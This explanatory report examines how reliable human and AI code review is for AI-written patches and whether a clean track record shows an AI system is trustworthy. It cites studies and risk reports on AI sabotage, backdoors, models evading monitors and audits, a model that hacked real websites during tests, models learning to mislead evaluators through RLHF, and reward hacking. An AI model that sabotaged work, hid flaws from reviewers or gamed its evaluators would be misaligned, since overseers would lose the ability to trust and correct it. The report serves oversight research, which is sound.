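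An explanation may not be enough. A name can give a patch credit it doesn't deserve, as the senior job titles did in Butler and colleagues' experiment. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that in broader research on AI advice, explanations can make people rely on the advice too much. They reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a review that reached a similar conclusion, along with five experiments in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or the stakes were higher.

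A reviewer of the payroll patch can test the statement "An eight-hour shift on 26 December now pays sixteen hours' wages, and this command shows it" in a minute, whereas "I've handled the holiday rules" gives them little to check. Having a responsible person may be useful mostly because reviewers then get specific, testable statements like the first.

### When a second reviewer helps

The benefit of requiring two approvals depends on whether the reviewers make different mistakes. The earlier invented example had 1,000 patches, with p = 0.20, m = 0.50 and a = 0.80. Suppose a second reviewer has the same m and a, and the project merges only patches that both accept.

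| Reviewers | Flawed patches accepted | Sound patches accepted | Flawed share among accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 100 | 640 | 13.5% |
| Two, with independent errors | 50 | 512 | 8.9% |
| Two who always agree | 100 | 640 | 13.5% |
| Two who miss the same flaws but judge sound patches independently | 100 | 512 | 16.3% |

Two independent reviewers both miss a flawed patch 25% of the time (0.50 × 0.50) and both accept a sound one 64% of the time. If the two always agree, the second approval adds no information. In the last row, two reviewers are worse than one because the second catches no flaws that the first missed but still rejects a fifth of the sound patches that the first accepted, perhaps over matters of taste.

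In general, let m′ and a′ be the shares of flawed and sound patches that the second reviewer accepts, counting only patches that the first reviewer has accepted. Then

odds of a flaw after two approvals = p / (1 - p) × m / a × m′ / a′

The second approval is evidence of soundness only if m′ is lower than a′. Its value depends on how well the second reviewer catches flaws that the first reviewer missed.

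Reviewers who never speak to each other will still miss some of the same flaws, because some flaws are hard for almost everyone to spot. In the experiment with the vacation-days program, 35% of reviewers overlooked the SQL injection and 79% overlooked the unchecked negative number. Two randomly chosen reviewers would therefore both overlook the SQL injection 12% of the time and the negative number 62% of the time, which averages 37% if the two flaws are equally common. Squaring the average miss rate of 57% gives only 32%, because it treats both flaws as equally hard to spot.

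Reviewers can also lose their independence by reading each other's comments before they review the code themselves. They may have little need to confer. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes older research on formal inspections, in which a team met to go through the code. Votta found that inspectors discovered most defects while preparing alone, and Johnson and Tjahjono found no significant difference in defect detection between inspections with and without meetings.

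An AI seems a promising second reviewer because it may notice different things than a person does. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark before merging, and people found the other half only afterward. Claude Opus 5, the best of the AI reviewers, listed 79.6% of the first group among its top five comments, compared with 64.2% of the second. It was therefore more likely to miss the bugs that reviewers had also missed, but an AI that finds nearly two-thirds of those bugs would still add a lot. Every patch in the benchmark had a bug, so the study doesn't provide the a′ needed to calculate how much.

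Two reviewers can write different comments and still tend to miss the same problems. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), 1,189 of ChatGPT's 1,290 review comments matched nothing a human reviewer had written. Some may have pointed to real problems that people missed, and others may have been irrelevant.

Using several AI models doesn't guarantee independence either. Yang and colleagues had one AI combine three reviews into a single list. When the three came from different models, the list included 66.8% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 52.8% of those found later. Three reviews from a single model did slightly better, at 68.0% and 53.6%.

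### Giving reviewers an AI's findings

An AI's comments can also change how a person reads code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* reports a 2024 experiment in which 29 current or former professional developers completed 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. They worked alone in a third of the reviews and started from a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4, in another third. In the rest, they started from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers presented as an AI's work.

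Reviewers who worked alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review also reported 50%, although that review already listed 42% on average. They kept most of its points and added little except more low-severity issues. They didn't save time or feel more confident, and their comments covered fewer different lines of code in total (371, compared with 484 for those working alone).

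With the complete list, reviewers usually reported every planted problem. Good advice can therefore greatly increase detection, but incomplete advice may replace the reviewer's own search. The researchers suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted comments. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation has reduced over-reliance in other settings, but the 2024 experiment didn't test this order.

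OpenAI had more encouraging results with models trained to criticize code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They could run it, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. The AI critics caught substantially more of the bugs than these reviewers did, even though the people inserting the bugs had tried to choose ones that a critic would sometimes miss.

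The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. On another set of programs, which contained ChatGPT's own errors, contractors working with a critic wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic alone. The code samples were short, and McAleese and colleagues don't claim these contractors were the best reviewers available.

The researchers also tested an AI critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the criticism rated the answer substantially lower 24% of the time. Without criticism, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. The gap overstates how much the critic helped people notice problems, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported one.

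### AI reviewers on plausible but wrong patches

Shen and colleagues' November 2026 experiment shows how much newer models miss when they have to give a verdict. It used 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but after the relabeling, 55 counted as wrong and 35 as correct.

Three models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. They could read the project's files and write and run their own tests, but had no access to the internet or the stronger tests. Their instructions were to reject a patch only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered.

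| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 |
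| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 |

Unlike most studies of human reviewers, this one gives both m and a. At high effort, Opus had m = 0.45 and a = 0.94, so its approval roughly halved the odds that a patch was wrong. If one in six patches were wrong before review, 8.8% of the accepted patches would still be wrong. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool with an AI review step, but the paper concludes that no setting is a strong safeguard.

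A model can have a high miss rate even when it notices many of the defects. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 named the defect and another 64 named part of it. A reviewer might notice, for example, that a patch fails on an unusual input, decide that the request didn't cover that input, and accept the patch while mentioning the failure in a comment. Across all the settings, 52% of reviews of wrong patches named the defect, but only 29% both named it and rejected the patch.

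Some of those acceptances may have been right. In a separate check, Opus 5.5 itself judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the request didn't require the behavior that the stronger test checked. Opus at high effort accepted 8 of the other 23. No person validated these judgments or the classification of what each review named, so both sets of figures are tentative.

A human reviewer can approve a patch while warning about a flaw in it, as an engineer at Manji's startup did. A project that records only the verdict loses that warning. The comments on an approved patch can therefore contain better evidence about a flaw than the approval does.

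The models also made many of the same mistakes. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their errors had been independent, they would both have accepted about 13 of these patches, but they both accepted 21. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only five more wrong patches than Opus stopped alone.

### Letting AI reviewers decide alone

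Organizations disagree about whether a person has to review code. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from Debian and the security foundation OWASP require human review of every pull request, while the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

Merge rates don't show whether AI reviewers miss more flaws than people do. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined agent-authored pull requests that had review comments but no formal verdict. Projects merged 45.2% of those with comments only from AI reviewers and 68.4% of those with comments only from people. In most of the AI-reviewed pull requests closed without merging, under a third of the comments raised anything important, by the researchers' keyword method. The paper concludes that such noise contributes to abandonment, but it didn't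 examine the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy.

AI reviewers are improving quickly. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, a model from February 2026 found 47.7% of the bugs, and one from July found 71.9%. Results were much worse on code from two large private projects, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project to find. Yang and colleagues recommend leaving review to AI alone only for narrow, low-stakes changes.

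### Computer-checked proof

For some programs, a developer can replace part of the reviewer's judgment with a proof. The developer writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program should do, and a person or an AI writes a proof that the program satisfies it. A program called a proof checker then verifies every step. If the checker is sound, nobody needs to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it, and the proof covers every input the specification describes, including ones no tester would think to try.

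People still have to judge whether the specification describes what they want. Suppose the payroll program's specification requires that everyone who works on a public holiday receive at least twice their normal pay. A program that pays ten times the normal rate satisfies it, and the checker will correctly accept the proof. The checker will also accept a proof for a program that pays the right amount but shows each employee everyone else's salary, because the specification covers only pay. The proof also depends on the mathematical description of the program matching what the computer runs.

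A specification can be much shorter than the code, which makes it easier to read closely. But if an agent writes both, it may build the same misunderstanding into each, and a reviewer can approve the specification without noticing, just as they might miss a flaw in code.

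## Can a record of accepted changes show that an AI system is trustworthy?

A computer-checked proof covers one program. A company that lets an AI system write most of its code also has to judge the system itself, because it will write future patches too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

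### How much Anthropic relies on human review

Anthropic publishes risk reports on whether its models might cause serious harm by acting against the company's intentions. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for programming.

Anthropic says that people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. These codebases contain most of the important code for developing models and running the company's systems, but only some of its research code. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for common errors, obvious security holes and differences between a change's stated purpose and its effects.

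The company considered six ways the model could do serious harm and rated every safeguard against them as weak or moderate. The table lists the safeguards that involve code review.

| Possible harm | Safeguard | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent, ordinary-looking poor work on safety research | Staff don't trust Claude's work without human review and other checks | Moderate |
| A few well-chosen acts of sabotage against safety research | The same | Weak |
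| A few well-chosen acts of sabotage against safety research | Monitoring, including of pull requests | Moderate |
| Backdoors in code that later models could use | Monitoring, including of pull requests, and automated code review | Moderate |
| A copy of the model running unsupervised inside the company | Monitoring, including of pull requests | Weak |

Human review has no rating of its own. In the first two rows, it is one of several checks, along with automated bug detection and confirming important results. In the other rows, the monitoring of pull requests seems to refer mainly to the check by a Claude model. Anthropic therefore claims at most that human review is part of a moderate safeguard.

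Anthropic expected only that deliberately poor work wouldn't lead it to fundamentally wrong conclusions about a high-priority project, or more than quadruple the time needed to build a particular experiment or safeguard correctly. A lot of bad code could be accepted without having either effect.

Anthropic argues that catching even a low percentage of targeted sabotage attempts would probably be enough, because one discovery would lead staff to search for others. If reviewers independently catch 10% of attempts, they have a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30. These odds favor the reviewers if the harm from the attempts they miss is reversible and if they recognize what they have caught. The Linux maintainers who rejected deliberately flawed patches apparently took them for honest mistakes, and a reviewer at an AI company who did the same would have no reason to search for more.

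We also don't know what share of attacks Anthropic's reviewers would catch. The company reports that its automated monitors caught most test attacks, but almost none that used the best strategy a METR tester devised. Its description of pull request review gives no similar figures for human reviewers.

Anthropic expects its staff to check Claude's work less as models become more reliable, and acknowledges that this will weaken human review as a safeguard. In August 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk posed by models acting against its intentions from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity tests, but thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

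### The case for relying on a good record

Real work has several advantages over a test as evidence about an AI system. The tasks are more varied than a tester would think of, mistakes have consequences, and people have months to notice them. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. That drop is evidence that the fixes worked, whatever their reviewers thought of them, but not that they added no flaws elsewhere.

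Anthropic also reports that for a year its staff have had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, even on the hardest tasks. This could be because Claude's code has improved or because staff check it less carefully. The errors in the previous example are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the code.

A long record may also be evidence against deception. Anthropic believes that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't reliably hide harmful goals across a huge volume of use. If they had consistently pursued such goals, someone should have seen warning signs, and the absence of these signs suggests that Anthropic's training methods tend not to produce models with harmful goals. METR similarly indicated in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Opus 4.6, that it would have been less confident without weeks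 of public use free of major incidents.

This argument is reasonable if people are likely to notice the warning signs. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) doubted that Anthropic would. Its AI had unintended internet access during 141,006 test runs, and in three cases it hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old runs. These were tests, not accepted patches, but the same problem applies to code. If nobody is looking for a certain kind of flaw, its absence from the record is no evidence that the code is free of it.

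### What 300 clean patches would show

Suppose a project has accepted 300 of an agent's patches and nobody has found a flaw in any of them. Let r be the agent's long-run rate of flaws among accepted patches, and assume for now that the patches are independent and that checking finds every flaw. The chance that n patches are all sound is

(1 - r)^n ≈ e^(-rn)

The chance that n patches contain no flaws is 5% when the flaw rate is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper bound on the flaw rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 patches the bound is 1%, so an agent with a higher flaw rate would produce 300 flawless patches less than 5% of the time.

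If checking finds only a share d of the flaws, the chance that a given patch has a flaw that someone finds is rd. The upper bound then becomes

3 / (nd)

| Share of flaws found, d | Upper bound on the flaw rate after 300 clean patches |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10% |

In the last row, as many as 30 of the 300 patches could be flawed even though nobody has found a problem. Low values of d are realistic when a project waits for flaws to show up, since many flaws don't lead to follow-up fixes. A record with one known flaw is weaker but still useful. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the bound at d = 0.5 rises from 2% to 3.2%.

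Independence is a generous assumption for patches by one AI model. If the model misunderstands how public holidays work, it may make the same mistake every time they come up, and never otherwise. If only 10 of the 300 patches involved holidays, there are really just 10 tests of that ability. Even with perfect checking, the bound for holiday-related patches is about 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, but it is less accurate for small numbers.)

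A bound of 1% might be good enough for changes to a website's layout, but it would be far too high for backdoors in a bank's software. To show that fewer than one patch in a million has a backdoor, a company would need to check three million patches and find no backdoors, if its checks could catch every one. If they could catch only a tenth, it would need to check 30 million.

Reliability researchers faced this problem long before AI coding agents existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered requirements such as no more than one failure per billion hours, which regulators applied to critical aircraft systems. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing many copies at once would shorten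 the test, but not nearly enough.

Littlewood and Strigini also showed that, if we know almost nothing else about a system that has run for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Similarly, if we initially consider every flaw rate equally likely and can find every flaw, then after 300 clean patches there is about a 50% chance that the next 300 will all be clean.

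We usually have other information, such as how engineers built the system and how similar ones performed. Littlewood and Strigini examined this evidence and concluded that it helps but can't establish the highest levels of reliability for complex software. Their argument still allows records to support more modest claims.

### Different tasks and different models

Developers choose what to delegate to an agent and may keep the difficult or dangerous tasks for themselves, so accepted patches aren't a random sample of the work it might do. Suppose an agent's accepted patches have flaws 0.5% of the time on routine tasks and 10% of the time on hard ones. If 90% of its tasks are routine, its overall flaw rate is 1.45%. If this low rate encourages developers to give it equal numbers of routine and hard tasks, the rate rises to 5.25%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

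A record of accepted changes leaves out the patches that reviewers rejected. An agent with 300 accepted patches might have submitted 310 or 3,000. If it submitted 3,000, the record could be clean largely because reviewers caught the bad patches. The record shows how the agent and its reviewers perform together, so it is much weaker evidence of how the agent would perform if a company reviewed its work less.

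A test at Anthropic showed how a change in working conditions could matter. Researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave to see whether an audit will detect it. One such model passed Anthropic's audit. It misbehaved under conditions that the company considered plausible but that didn't occur in its current internal use. Anthropic noted that those conditions could arise if, for example, staff gave the model a new tool. The company's monitoring did detect the misbehavior when it happened, and its audits had caught the misbehaving models in all previous exercises like this.

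OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing evaluations hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to develop better evaluations. An agent's good record on hour-long tasks may be a poor guide to what it will do when it can work for days.

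A record of accepted changes also becomes less relevant when a new model replaces the one that earned it. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it gave less weight than before to the good record of its earlier models, because capability had increased more than between previous releases. It still considered the record some evidence, since the parts of development that matter most for the model's goals were similar enough. This approach seems sensible, though it is hard to say how much less weight the record should get.

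More capable models may also be harder to compare with their predecessors. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August report on an unreleased model, in which the company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, partly because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in capability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly calls it a distant goal to make structured safety arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

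A model that can tell what is at stake could also behave well until it has more to gain from behaving badly, as Jia Tan did by first contributing helpful patches to XZ Utils. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle avoid detectable misconduct for months, and that its good behavior then wouldn't be sufficient evidence of trustworthiness. The company considers this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, because it would expect earlier, clumsier failures to have given some warning.

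### Training on approval

A record also becomes less informative if developers train the model on the same approval that they later cite as evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The model's ratings can improve because it is right more often or because raters miss more of its mistakes.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested this with questions about long texts and with programming problems. Evaluators had only a few minutes to judge each answer. After training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. This share is the miss rate m, so its rise made approval weaker evidence of correctness.

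The researchers then tried a reward that was never wrong. For programming, the model received it only if its program passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the model had learned to give correct answers without learning to explain them well, and unconvinced evaluators often chose "unsure". A model can therefore become more accurate without reviewers approving its work more often, and a company that picked the version its reviewers approved most often might pick a less accurate one.

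The experiment used 2024 models and hurried evaluators rather than maintainers who know their project, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for a current coding agent. It still shows that training on human approval can raise the miss rate even if nobody intends it to.

Newer evidence suggests that imperfect rewards are still a problem. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic searched its training tasks for ways to earn a reward without doing the task as intended. It found and fixed many problems, but not all of them in time, and it hasn't measured how many the search misses. This evidence concerns training tasks in general, so it doesn't show whether the model became better at getting flawed code past reviewers.

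Training can also discourage a model from doing deliberately poor work. Anthropic points out that rewarding success on coding tasks with checkable results has this effect on those tasks, and that the effect probably carries over to some safety research. It rated this safeguard as weak. The the benefit would be greatest where an automated check can determine whether the code is correct, and smallest for flaws that both tests and reviewers miss.

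A developer could test whether training has had the effect that Wen and colleagues found by giving reviewers patches the model wrote for the same tasks before and after the training. The developer would separately establish which patches are flawed, then compare the share of flawed patches that reviewers missed in each set.

### Measuring the reviewers and following the outcomes

Most of these weaknesses come from relying on patches that nobody has examined since their approval. Suppose a company has accepted 10,000 patches from one model. It picks 300 at random and has specialists examine them closely, using methods that found 80% of the flaws in a trial with known answers. If they find nothing, the upper bound on the flaw rate is

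3 / (300 × 0.8) = 1.25%

Because the sample is random, the bound applies to all 10,000 patches, whatever their mixture of tasks. Before changing that mixture, the company could examine separate samples of patches from routine and hard tasks. It would also have to measure how often it detects each kind of flaw.

If the company has also measured how often its reviewers miss flaws, it can estimate how many flawed patches would get through without them. Suppose reviewers accept 20% of flawed patches and 80% of sound ones, so that approval divides the odds of a flaw by four. If up to 1.25% of accepted patches are flawed, then up to about 4.8% of submitted patches are. A company that was comfortable with 1.25% might reasonably find 4.8% too high and keep its reviewers.

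Companies can also learn from flaws that caused incidents. Anthropic ran its automated Claude reviewer on past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The checks in use at the time had missed those bugs, so the result is good evidence that adding the reviewer would help. It doesn't give us d for hidden flaws, because these bugs had already caused incidents and been traced to their source. Bugs that nobody has noticed could be easier or harder for the reviewer to find, and a random audit would better estimate how many of them remain.
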